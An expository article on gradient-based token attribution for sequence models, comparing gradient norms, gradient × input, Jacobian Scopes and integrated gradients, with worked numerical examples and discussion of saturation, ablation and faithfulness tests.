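# Gradient saliency and integrated gradients for sequence models: what each measures and how to choose

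## How a sequence model's output is turned into a score for each token

Token attribution methods explain one output of a neural network in terms of its input. Given a text and a result the network computed from it, such as the probability that a film review is positive, an attribution method gives each token, or piece of the text, an attribution score for its influence on the result. Developers use these scores mainly for debugging. For example, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes sentiment classifiers that learned to ignore most of a review whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A good attribution method would give its highest scores to the rating.

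The techniques apply to any sequence model, a network that reads an ordered series of units. This is usually a language model, but it can also be a model of DNA. Two groups of methods use the network's gradients. Gradient saliency scores a token by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the token. Integrated gradients and related methods take the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a chosen reference input, and divide it among the tokens. The two approaches can rank the same tokens quite differently. Two versions of gradient saliency can too, because computing either kind of score requires choosing what to differentiate and how to reduce the result to one number per token.

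### From text to gradients

A language model works on tokens. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens and matches each one to an entry in a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a word but may be part of one. For example, a tokenizer can split "spending" into "_sp" and "ending" (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). In a DNA model, a token can be a single letter of the sequence.

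The model then looks up each token in a table and fetches its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the model acquired in training. Everything after the lookup is continuous arithmetic. In the notation of Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, the embeddings x₁, …, x_T go in and the network returns a vector y at the last position. Multiplying y by a matrix gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

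p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

An attribution method explains a single number, called the target output. This may be the logit, probability or log-probability of one possible next token. For an answer several tokens long, the Captum library adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

The gradient of the target output with respect to an embedding is a list of slopes, one per dimension. Each slope is the rate at which the target output changes as that dimension changes and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass, which takes little time. On one example, Liu and colleagues timed the backward pass at 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass that makes the prediction.

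Gradients are taken with respect to embeddings rather than tokens because a derivative requires a quantity that can vary by an arbitrarily small amount. Tokens are discrete, so nothing in the vocabulary lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", and the lookup that maps a token to its embedding is not a differentiable function. The embedding is the earliest point in the computation where small changes make sense. However, a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't correspond to any token, so the gradient describes how the network behaves on vectors very close to one that a text can produce, not how it behaves on other texts.

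### Many slopes, one score

If a token's embedding has 768 dimensions, its gradient has 768 values, which must be combined into one score. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, call the rules for combining them "composition schemes". Bastings and colleagues list the rules in use: the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the L2 norm (the length of the vector), the mean, and the dot product of the gradient with the embedding.

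Among all changes of a small length ε to a token's embedding, the one along the gradient raises the target output the most. To first order, the increase is ε times the L2 norm of the gradient (the gradient norm). Liu and colleagues define a token's influence in this way. Because a norm is never negative, it gives the size of the response but not its sign.

The dot product, usually called gradient × input, keeps a sign because it measures change along the direction of the embedding. It estimates how far the target output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the local slope stayed constant. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, point out a second interpretation. A word can be written as a vector with a 1 at its own place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying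 this vector by a matrix gives the embedding. Gradient × input is then the derivative of the target output with respect to that 1, which represents "how much" of the word is present.

A small example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how much the rules' scores can differ. Token A has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (4, −3). Token B has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, 1).

| Reduction | Token A | Token B | Higher score |
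|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the gradient | √(16 + 9) = 5 | √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41 | A |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 1 = 2 | A |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Gradient × input | 4 − 6 = −2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | B |

Changing a token's embedding by 0.01 in the most effective direction moves the output by 0.05 for token A but only 0.014 for token B. However, A's gradient is almost perpendicular to its embedding, so scaling the embedding up lowers the output only slightly. By linear approximation, setting A's embedding to zero would raise the target output by 2, and setting B's to zero would lower it by 3. B therefore ranks above A even when the signs are dropped, whereas the gradient norm ranks A first.

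A's score is low partly because the products for its two dimensions, 4 and −6, offset each other. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs of several kinds when some are missing, takes absolute values to prevent such cancellation. In the example, summing the absolute products would give A a score of 10 and B a score of 3, so A would again have the higher score.

Real models produce the same disagreements. Bastings and colleagues give an example in which a BERT classifier (a transformer that reads the whole text at once) predicted the sentiment of a film review. The gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, while gradient × input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier was reacting to actors' names would not know what to conclude from these scores.

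Poerner and colleagues compared gradient × input with the gradient norm on older recurrent and convolutional networks. They shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time, and checked whether the top-scoring word came from a document of the class that the network had predicted. For one recurrent network on newsgroup posts, gradient × input succeeded in 79% of cases and the gradient norm in 45%, while a random choice would succeed in 20%. For the same type of network on restaurant and business reviews, the norm succeeded in 61% of cases, which is worse than the 69% expected by chance. They attributed the norm's poor results to its inability to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

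That is a fair reading, but the test requires evidence in favour of a class, which a norm does not measure. The same is true of Ding and Koehn's test, in which nouns that agree with a predicted verb should score higher than nouns that do not. They consider the norm unsuited to this test because it can never assign a negative score. Even so, with the plain gradient, the norm performed about as well as gradient × input. The two differed clearly only when Ding and Koehn averaged the gradients over noisy copies of the input. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), the norm measures how sensitive the output is to a position in the text, while the dot product estimates what the particular word in that position contributed.

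### Logit or probability

The token scores also depend on which output is chosen as the target. The simplest case is a classifier with a single logit z, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). By the chain rule, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z, and the gradient of log p is (1 − p) times the gradient of z.

| Target output | Factor on the logit's gradient | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
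|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

At p = 0.99 the gradient of the probability is about a hundred times smaller than that of the logit. Gradients this small can be hard to interpret, as *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports for a recurrent language model whose gradients were tiny relative to its prediction scores. This is called saturation, where the model's function is so flat that an input's gradient is near zero even though the input matters. A sigmoid or softmax adds to any flatness in the rest of the network. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses gradients with respect to the model's parameters, because it traces outputs to training examples, but it derives the same factor 1 − p and recommends the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as a target that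 avoids it. For a sigmoid, the log-odds is the logit.

On a single input, the factor is the same for every token, so it shrinks all the scores without changing their ranking. The ranking can change when a method combines gradients from several inputs, as integrated gradients does along its path from the reference input, because p differs from point to point. Suppose the path has only two points. At the first, where p = 0.5, the logit's gradient gives token C a score of 2 and token D a score of 1. At the second, where p = 0.99, it gives C a score of 1 and D a score of 3. The averages are 1.5 for C and 2 for D, so D ranks higher. With the probability as target, the first point's scores are multiplied by 0.25 and the second's by 0.0099. The averages become about 0.25 for C and 0.14 for D, so C ranks higher. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues,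 2020) makes the same point about image classifiers, explaining that the softmax shrinks the gradients at points where the probability is close to 1 and so gives relatively more weight to points where it is lower.

With many possible outputs, as in a language model, even the ranking on a single input can change. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of the softmax. For an output c and any input quantity x, it amounts to

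∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σ_i p_i ∂z_i/∂x)

The bracket holds the slope of the target logit minus the probability-weighted average slope of all the logits. A token that raises every logit equally has no effect on the prediction, so the gradient of the probability is zero, but the gradient of the target logit can be arbitrarily large. Lerma and Lucas add that two trained networks could give identical probabilities around an input and still have very different logit gradients. The log-probability does not share this problem. Its gradient is the probability's gradient divided by p_c, so the two gradients rank the tokens of a given input identically.

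Lerma and Lucas therefore favour probabilities in general, and logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. *GAUGE* uses the logit for that reason. Poerner and colleagues report mixed results. For gradient × input on a convolutional network, the logit did better on twenty newsgroup topics (89% against 81%) and the probability did better on two-class reviews (95% against 86%). They suggest that training a network on only two classes does little to separate the evidence for each, so much of the evidence for one class lowers the other's logit, an effect the target logit alone does not capture. A difference between two logits would capture it and cancel any shift common to both.

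The target can be the shape of the whole predicted distribution or the model's confidence, instead of a single token's score. Liu and colleagues also compute gradient norms for these two targets, and the norms can pick out different words from the ones that matter to a particular logit.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Gradients predict the effect of small changes. Ablation measures the effect of a large one: the experimenter removes or replaces a token, runs the model again and records how the target output changes. For a token i the result is

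f(x) − f(x with token i replaced)

where f is the target output. The replacement may be a vector of zeros, a padding or mask token, or another word, and some experimenters delete the token outright. Scoring n tokens one at a time takes n + 1 forward passes.

An ablation directly observes how the model responds to a changed input, but the result can be misleading. If either of two words is enough to produce a prediction, removing one at a time changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. The altered text may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Captum's developers give the example of a prompt about a man who lives in "Palm Coast, FL", where replacing only "Palm" leaves a city that does not exist in Florida. Bastings and Filippova observe that a drop in the output may then come from the strange input rather than the loss of an important word.

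Researchers often use ablation to judge how faithful other attribution methods are, meaning how well their scores reflect what the model actually depends on. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is agreement with human intuition. Poerner and colleagues give an example of the difference. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in the electronics group. One attribution method marked the name as evidence for electronics, and a human annotator did not. The network probably did rely on the name, even though it has nothing to do with electronics.

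Nobody can directly observe what a large network depends on, so each study of faithfulness uses an indirect test. Liu and colleagues replace the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measure how much the log-probability of the correct next token falls. Bastings and colleagues insert special tokens that determine the label into part of the training data, confirm that the trained model almost always predicts the label these tokens indicate, and count how often a method ranks them at the top. Ding and Koehn check whether the scores stay stable when they swap in words that should make no difference, or when they replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. These tests can favour different methods, so a claim that a method is faithful means little without the name of the test.

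Researchers who accept all these definitions still disagree about what a token's score should measure. Liu and colleagues measure how the output responds to small changes around the actual input. Proponents of integrated gradients want the scores to add up to the total change in output between a reference input and the actual one. Bastings and Filippova ask researchers to state what an explanation is for and who will use it before choosing a method.

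## The case for local gradients: how the output responds to small changes

Local gradients measure how a model's output responds to small changes in the input it received. Researchers can score every token with one backward pass, without a second input for comparison. The idea came to language models from image recognition.

### From pixels to words

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked an image's pixels by their influence on the score a network gives to one class. They began with a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values and S is the class score. They reasoned that the size of each weight in w gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. This approximation is the first-order Taylor expansion, and its weights are the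 gradient of the class score at that image. They also interpreted the gradient's largest values as marking the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most".

They expected these pixels to lie on the object itself, and used them to locate objects in photographs for a 2013 competition. Their network was trained only on labels naming what each image showed, not on the objects' positions. Boxes derived from its gradients still had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on positions. The gradients therefore carried information about where the object was, but the competition did not test whether the network relied on the marked pixels.

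In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the same expansion to text, with word embeddings in place of pixels. They trained three recurrent networks to judge sentiment. These networks read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. For "I hate the movie", all three had their largest gradients at "hate". The word still stood out in a longer sentence that went on to mention seeing the film last night. The lecture notes *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) restate the second reading for text, describing the method as finding the words that need to change the least to change the class score the most.

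### The largest change within a small distance

That reading follows from a short derivation. Let f be the target output, x the embedding of one token and g the gradient of f with respect to x. If the embedding changes by a small vector δ and everything else stays fixed, the Taylor expansion gives

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖‖δ‖, with equality when the input change δ points along the gradient g or directly against it. Among input changes of length at most ε, the largest first-order change in the output therefore has size ε‖g‖. The gradient norm is the largest first-order change in the output per unit of input distance.

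Token A in the earlier example has the gradient (4, −3). The step of length 0.01 that increases the output most is (0.008, −0.006), which gives the increase of 0.05 found there. A step of the same length at right angles to the gradient, (0.006, 0.008), changes the output by 0.024 − 0.024 = 0. The norm gives the increase per unit of step length when the experimenter can choose the best direction.

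Other norms correspond to other definitions of a small change. If each dimension can move by up to ε independently, the largest change in the output is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses this norm as its score for GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. If the total movement across all dimensions is limited to ε, the output changes most when all the movement is along the steepest dimension, so the score is the largest absolute slope. Simonyan and colleagues took this maximum over the three colour channels of each pixel. For token A, the L2, L1 and maximum scores are 5, 7 and 4.

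Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of a study with human participants partly because it lacks a sign. Using any of the norms also assumes that a step of a given size is an equally small change for every token, which is not obviously right. A step of 0.01 is 1% of an embedding of length 1 but 0.1% of an embedding of length 10.

### Removing or swapping a token

The same expansion also gives estimates for particular large changes. To set the embedding to zero, take δ = −x. The output then changes by about −g·x, so the estimated loss is

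f(x) − f(0) ≈ g·x

Gradient × input approximates ablation with a vector of zeros. Yin and Neubig point out that it takes less computation than ablation.

To replace one token with another, take δ as the difference between their embeddings:

f(x_new) − f(x_old) ≈ g·(x_new − x_old)

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this estimate to find small edits that mislead a text classifier. Its tokens are single characters, and its target output is the classifier's loss, which rises as the correct class becomes less probable. Each character is represented by a vector with a single 1 among zeros, as words are in Poerner and colleagues' work. A swap moves the 1 from the old character's place to the new one's, so its estimated effect is the loss's derivative with respect to the new character's entry minus its derivative with respect to the old one's. This equals the formula above, because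 each derivative is the dot product of g with that character's embedding.

One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate how every possible single-token swap would change the output. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about ten million such swaps, and measuring each effect exactly would take a separate forward pass.

For token A, with embedding (1, 2) and gradient (4, −3), the expansion gives four different answers to four questions:

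| Change to token A | δ | Estimated change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.01 along the gradient | (0.008, −0.006) | +0.05 |
| Set the embedding to zero | (−1, −2) | +2 |
| Swap for a token at (2, 1) | (1, −1) | +7 |
| Swap for a token at (4, 6) | (3, 4) | 0 |

The first swap covers a distance of only 1.41, but its estimated effect is close to the maximum for that distance, 5 × 1.41 ≈ 7.07. The second covers a distance of 5 but has an estimated effect of zero. A developer can infer from a high gradient norm that some changes to the token matter a lot, but not which ones.

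These estimates are clearly good enough to find damaging edits. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, a news classifier assigned a story about Soweto's 100th birthday to "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved it to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. By combining several edits and recomputing the gradient as they went, they misled the classifier on more than 90% of texts while changing at most 10% of the characters, even when they required 90% confidence in the wrong answer. Random character changes were much less effective. But an attacker needs only one edit that works, so the attack's success does not establish that the estimated sizes were accurate or that the highest-ranked swap was the most damaging.

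The error in the linear estimate usually grows with the size of the change. Take f(x) = x² at x = 2, where the slope is 4. Moving to 2.01 raises the output by 0.0401, and the linear estimate is 0.04. Moving to 0 lowers the output by 4, but the linear estimate is a drop of 8. A single gradient is not enough to measure this error, but one forward pass on the changed input is.

### Sensitivity and saliency

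Bastings and Filippova call the output's response to a change "sensitivity" and the actual word's contribution "saliency." They count both integrated gradients and gradient × input as measures of saliency.

A linear function shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Suppose the output is 5a + b, with a = 0.1 and b = 3. The output is five times as sensitive to a as to b, but a contributes only 0.5 to the total of 3.5, while b contributes 3. Simonyan and colleagues motivated their method with an example that treats weights as measures of importance, which would rank a first. In one sentence, Li and colleagues treat the size of a derivative as both the sensitivity of the decision to a dimension and that dimension's contribution.

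Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?*, object to this step. They accept that gradients measure sensitivity by definition, but report experiments in which gradients did not necessarily find the features that were important to a prediction. A proponent of the gradient norm can coherently reply that it is only meant to measure sensitivity, but that narrows the method's use. It helps a developer find the words where a small change would most affect the output, but it doesn't measure how much each word contributed to the result.

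### Averaging over noise

Even as a measure of sensitivity, a gradient can depend heavily on the exact point at which it is computed. Many networks contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. At an input of −0.01 the slope of such a unit is 0, and at 0.01 it is 1. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces this effect by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the results:

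(1/n) Σ_i ∇f(x + ε_i), with each ε_i drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Averaging and differentiation can be done in either order, so as n grows, the result approaches the gradient of the average of f over noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad therefore measures the sensitivity of a smoothed version of the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad's scores as slightly less local than those of the plain gradient.

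The average slope depends on the amount of noise. For the unit above, at an input of −0.01, noise with σ = 0.001 almost never reaches the positive side, so the average slope is about 0. With σ = 0.01 it is about 0.16, and with σ = 1 it is about 0.50. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that, in general, σ determines the value to which SmoothGrad converges. It also notes that some noisy copies of an image fall outside the range of valid inputs, and estimates the resulting noise in the scores at up to 12.6%.

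Embeddings have no fixed range, unlike pixel brightness, so there is no obvious limit at which to cut off the noise. Almost every noisy copy of a text also consists of vectors that match no tokens. Averaging the gradient vectors and then taking the norm gives the sensitivity of the smoothed function, but averaging the norms does not. For example, gradients of +1 and −1 average to 0, while their norms average to 1.

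### Jacobian Scopes: three outputs to explain

Simonyan's method and its early versions for text explain one score. Jacobian Scopes, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, extend the same local analysis to a language model's whole prediction. They start from y, the vector of d numbers from which the model computes its next-token logits. The Jacobian J_t is a d-by-d table of how each number in y responds to each number in the embedding of token t. With d = 2,048, it has about four million entries for every token, and computing it in full takes 2,048 backward passes.

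Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing a direction v in the space of y and setting the target output to v·y. Backpropagation then gives the vector–Jacobian product vᵀJ_t for all tokens in one pass. A token's influence is the length of that product:

Influence_t = ‖vᵀJ_t‖

By Cauchy–Schwarz, this gradient norm is the largest first-order change in y along v per unit change in the token's embedding. The choice of v determines which change in y the norm measures.

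| Variant | Direction v | What it explains | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The row of the output matrix W for a chosen token | That token's logit | Questions of meaning and bias |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which the predicted distribution changes fastest | The distribution as a whole | Text with several acceptable continuations |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of y itself | The model's confidence | Series of numbers in a prompt |

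Semantic Scope is the familiar gradient norm of a logit. In one example with a LLaMA-3.2 model, "Columbia" most influenced the prediction that a person was "liberal", and "the South" most influenced the prediction "conservative".

Fisher Scope is less direct, because the obvious definition uses a gradient that is zero for every token. The usual measure of how far a distribution q has moved from another, p, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i), which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Let p be the model's prediction on the actual input and q its prediction after a small change to one token. With no change, q equals p and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. The formula also shows this. The slope of each term is −(p_i/q_i) times the slope of q_i, and at the actual input p_i/q_i = 1, so the gradient is minus the sum of the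 slopes of the q_i. That sum is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

The leading effect of a change δ is therefore quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀF_tδ, where F_t = J_tᵀFJ_t and F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the predicted probabilities. The expression δᵀF_tδ is the variance of the logit changes in δ, weighted by those probabilities. It is zero when δ raises every logit equally. With two equally likely tokens, raising one logit by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.00125, and raising it by 0.2 gives about 0.005, four times as much.

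A second-order quantity would normally require second derivatives of the network, which are expensive. In this case they drop out, because they appear multiplied by the slope of the divergence, which is zero. The Jacobian and the predicted probabilities are enough. Averaged over random directions of δ, the divergence is proportional to

Σ_i λ_i ‖u_iᵀJ_t‖²

where the u_i are the eigenvectors of F, directions at right angles to one another, and λ_i is the sensitivity of the distribution along each. Fisher Scope keeps only the direction with the largest λ and uses ‖u₁ᵀJ_t‖ as the score. That is a substantial shortcut. Over 1,000 passages, the first direction accounted for on average about 37% of the sum of the λ_i, and the first ten for about 65%. Liu and colleagues defend the choice with ablation tests, in which adding up to 255 further directions improved the results only slightly.

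A translation of Dante illustrates the variant. When the model translated "mondo", it gave a high probability to "world", and the influence came mainly from "mondo". At a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the influence came from several source words, and the probability was spread over several possible openings, so explaining the logit of only one would have left out the others.

Temperature Scope splits y into its length β and its direction. The direction fixes the relative sizes of the logits, and β multiplies all of them. If the direction gives two tokens the values 1 and 0, their probabilities are 73% and 27% when β = 1, and 95% and 5% when β = 3. Liu and colleagues prove that the entropy of the prediction, a standard measure of its uncertainty, always falls as β rises while the direction stays fixed. An input token can also affect the model's confidence by changing the direction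 of y, but Temperature Scope does not measure that effect.

In a prompt of numbers from a simulated chaotic system, this variant gave high scores to earlier stretches that resembled the one just before the cut-off. For a random walk, it gave most weight to recent numbers. Semantic Scope suited the first task poorly because the model spread its prediction over about 20 plausible numbers, and the logit of the correct one, "84", represents only one of them. These examples are individual sequences, and there is no independent record of what the model used.

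All three variants take a single backward pass. Fisher Scope also needs the direction u₁, which is computed from W and the predicted probabilities without another pass through the network. Liu and colleagues measured the 0.027 seconds mentioned earlier on a translation example, using an NVIDIA RTX A4000 GPU with parameter gradients switched off. They estimate that integrated gradients with 20 points takes about 20 times as much computation as Semantic Scope.

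### Text has no small edits

Tokens are discrete, so every edit to a text replaces at least one embedding with another from the embedding table. Even a one-letter edit can greatly change the network's internal representation. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the words nearest to "loral" in that representation were "moral" and "coral". A critic can reasonably ask why small changes to an embedding matter if no text can produce them.

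The swap formula partly answers this objection because it already deals with real edits. A developer can restrict the candidates to actual tokens, rank them by g·(x_new − x_old), and run the model on the highest-ranked ones to check. The gradient then helps choose which swaps to test, and its errors waste only a few forward passes. This answer is persuasive for swaps but much less so for the gradient norm, because the direction in which the output changes fastest may not lead to any token. The norm multiplied by the distance to a new token is an upper limit on the estimated effect of the swap, and the real effect can exceed that limit if the function curves.

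Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested word swaps that approximate small changes to the input. On a film-review classifier, they allowed only replacements with a very similar embedding and the same part of speech, and excluded common function words. In one case, replacing "good" with "terrific" in an otherwise negative review changed the predicted sentiment. But they could change the prediction with one or two swaps in only 41 reviews, 2% of those classified correctly. The swaps may have shifted the classifier's confidence more often than they reversed its prediction.

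Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem under the heading "linearized causality", where they say that their scores hold only close enough to the input for a linear approximation to be good. They respond with evidence that local scores often predict the effect of removing whole tokens. If that holds for a given model and task, it matters less in practice that tokens can't be changed by infinitesimal amounts. This still needs testing, since the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

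### Gradients that fade with distance

Another objection is that gradients in recurrent networks can shrink with distance. An early word affects the output through every later step, and the chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor for each step. If each factor is 0.9, 35% of the gradient remains after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50.

In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) analysed this fading, which they called vanishing saliency, in the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control how much of its memory it keeps. The gates help carry information forward, but in the paper's approximation each step still multiplies the gradient by a product of numbers between 0 and 1, including the setting of the "forget gate".

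To measure it, they generated 100-step series of random noise and added a block of raised or lowered values that determined the class. They then compared the sizes of the gradients with the input using an overlap score, where 1 is a perfect match. They also tested a modified LSTM with an attention mechanism that, at each step, can draw directly on all earlier inputs.

| Position of the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | Modified LSTM: accuracy | Modified LSTM: overlap |
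|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row is weak evidence against gradients. The LSTM's accuracy was 53.4% with two classes, so it had hardly learned the task, and a faithful method should give small gradients at the signal. The middle row is a stronger objection, because the network classified 98.6% of cases correctly and so must have used the signal, yet the overlap was zero. The overlap score depends on the size of the gradients as well as their position, so it falls if they are all small. However, the gradient maps in Ismail and colleagues' paper also show values only at the last few steps.

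A test on brain scans avoids the difficulty with the overlap score. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify the task a person was performing in a scanner, using recordings of the task followed by a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top-scoring features came from that period. Removing the LSTM's top 10% of features lowered its accuracy by 2%, while removing the features identified from the modified network's gradients lowered it by 6%. The modified network's gradients therefore located what the LSTM relied on better than the LSTM's own gradients did.

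Li and colleagues had found the same problem in text. Their simplest recurrent network rated "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, although its gradients were concentrated on the second clause. The network confidently rated that clause as positive when given it alone, so the first clause must have decided the result despite its low scores. They concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate what each word contributes.

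Defenders of local gradients can answer that this is mainly a fault of one architecture. In a transformer, attention connects every earlier token directly to the last position, so the number of factors in the chain depends on the number of layers, not on the distance between words. The success of the modified LSTM supports this answer, as does an LSTM with ordinary self-attention, whose overlap scores were nearly the same for all three positions (0.045 to 0.048). The answer is largely convincing for transformers, but it is little help to someone who has to explain an existing LSTM, because adding attention produces a different network.

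Transformers have their own positional effects. For the random walk, Liu and colleagues found raised scores at the start of the prompt, which they attribute to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to put heavy attention on the first tokens regardless of their content. A word with a short path to the output can still lack a useful gradient, because saturation can occur at any distance. Integrated gradients address saturation by using gradients at points other than the actual input.

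## The case for integrating along a path from a reference input

The main argument for comparing the actual input with a reference input, as integrated gradients do, is saturation. Take a network with a single input x and the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient × input, yet the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients and used this example to show how a local gradient can miss an input that matters.

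The gradient at x = 2 is correctly zero, since moving x from 2 to 2.01 doesn't change the output. But explaining why the output is 1 and not 0 requires knowing how it changed between x = 0 and x = 1, which the gradient at x = 2 doesn't measure.

Saturation also explains why ablation can miss two words that are each enough to produce a prediction. For two harsh words in a film review, a simple model is

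f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

where each x is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. With both words present the output is 1 and both gradients are 0, and removing either word leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients give each word a score of 0.5.

### Averaging the gradient along a line

The method uses the gradients at all points on the straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x. The point a fraction α of the way along is x′ + α(x − x′). The score for input dimension i is

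IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the target output. The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance that dimension i travels.

For the one-input example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the points on the line are 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. For the two harsh words, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the output stops rising halfway along. Each word's input changes by 1 with an average slope of 0.5, so each word's score is 0.5.

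Averaging also removes the error that curvature causes in gradient × input. For f(x) = x² at x = 2, gradient × input is 4 × 2 = 8, but moving x to 0 lowers the output by only 4. The slope at the point 2α is 4α, which averages 2 along the line from 0 to 2, so integrated gradients give 2 × 2 = 4.

In a language model, i runs over every dimension of every token's embedding. A token's score is the sum of its dimensions' scores. This sum equals the dot product of the average gradient with the difference between the token's embedding and the reference embedding, so every score depends on the choice of reference. If the reference is all zeros, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' text experiments, this is gradient × input with an averaged gradient in place of the local one.

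Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that predicted the type of answer a question called for. The method highlighted "how many" in questions that the model classified as asking for a number, and "charles" in a question that it classified as yes-or-no. A developer would want to know about the "charles" result, because a name should not determine the type of answer. In a translation system, the method attributed most of the score for the German "morgen" to "morning". They considered the results intuitive, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

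### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from two standard results of calculus. Let h(α) be the output at the point a fraction α along the line:

h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

By the chain rule, the slope of h combines the slopes of F in all dimensions, each multiplied by how fast that dimension moves:

h′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this slope from 0 to 1 gives the total change in h:

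∫₀¹ h′(α) dα = h(1) − h(0) = F(x) − F(x′)

Integrating the sum term by term gives the scores IG_i, so

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

To prove completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues required F to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions, but it rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path itself.

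The second condition fails for the function max(x₁, x₂) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The function has no gradient anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂, so integrated gradients are undefined for this path. For inputs very near that line, they exist but are unstable. At (1, 1.01) the second input is larger all along the path and gets the full score of 1.01, while the first gets 0. At (1.01, 1) the scores swap. Both pairs of scores satisfy completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that gradient discontinuities from ReLU or max functions can make the scores this sensitive to the input.

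Completeness also depends on giving every part of the path equal weight. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that uneven weighting generally breaks it. In the one-input example, averaging over only the second half of the line would give a score of 0, and over only the first half would give 2.

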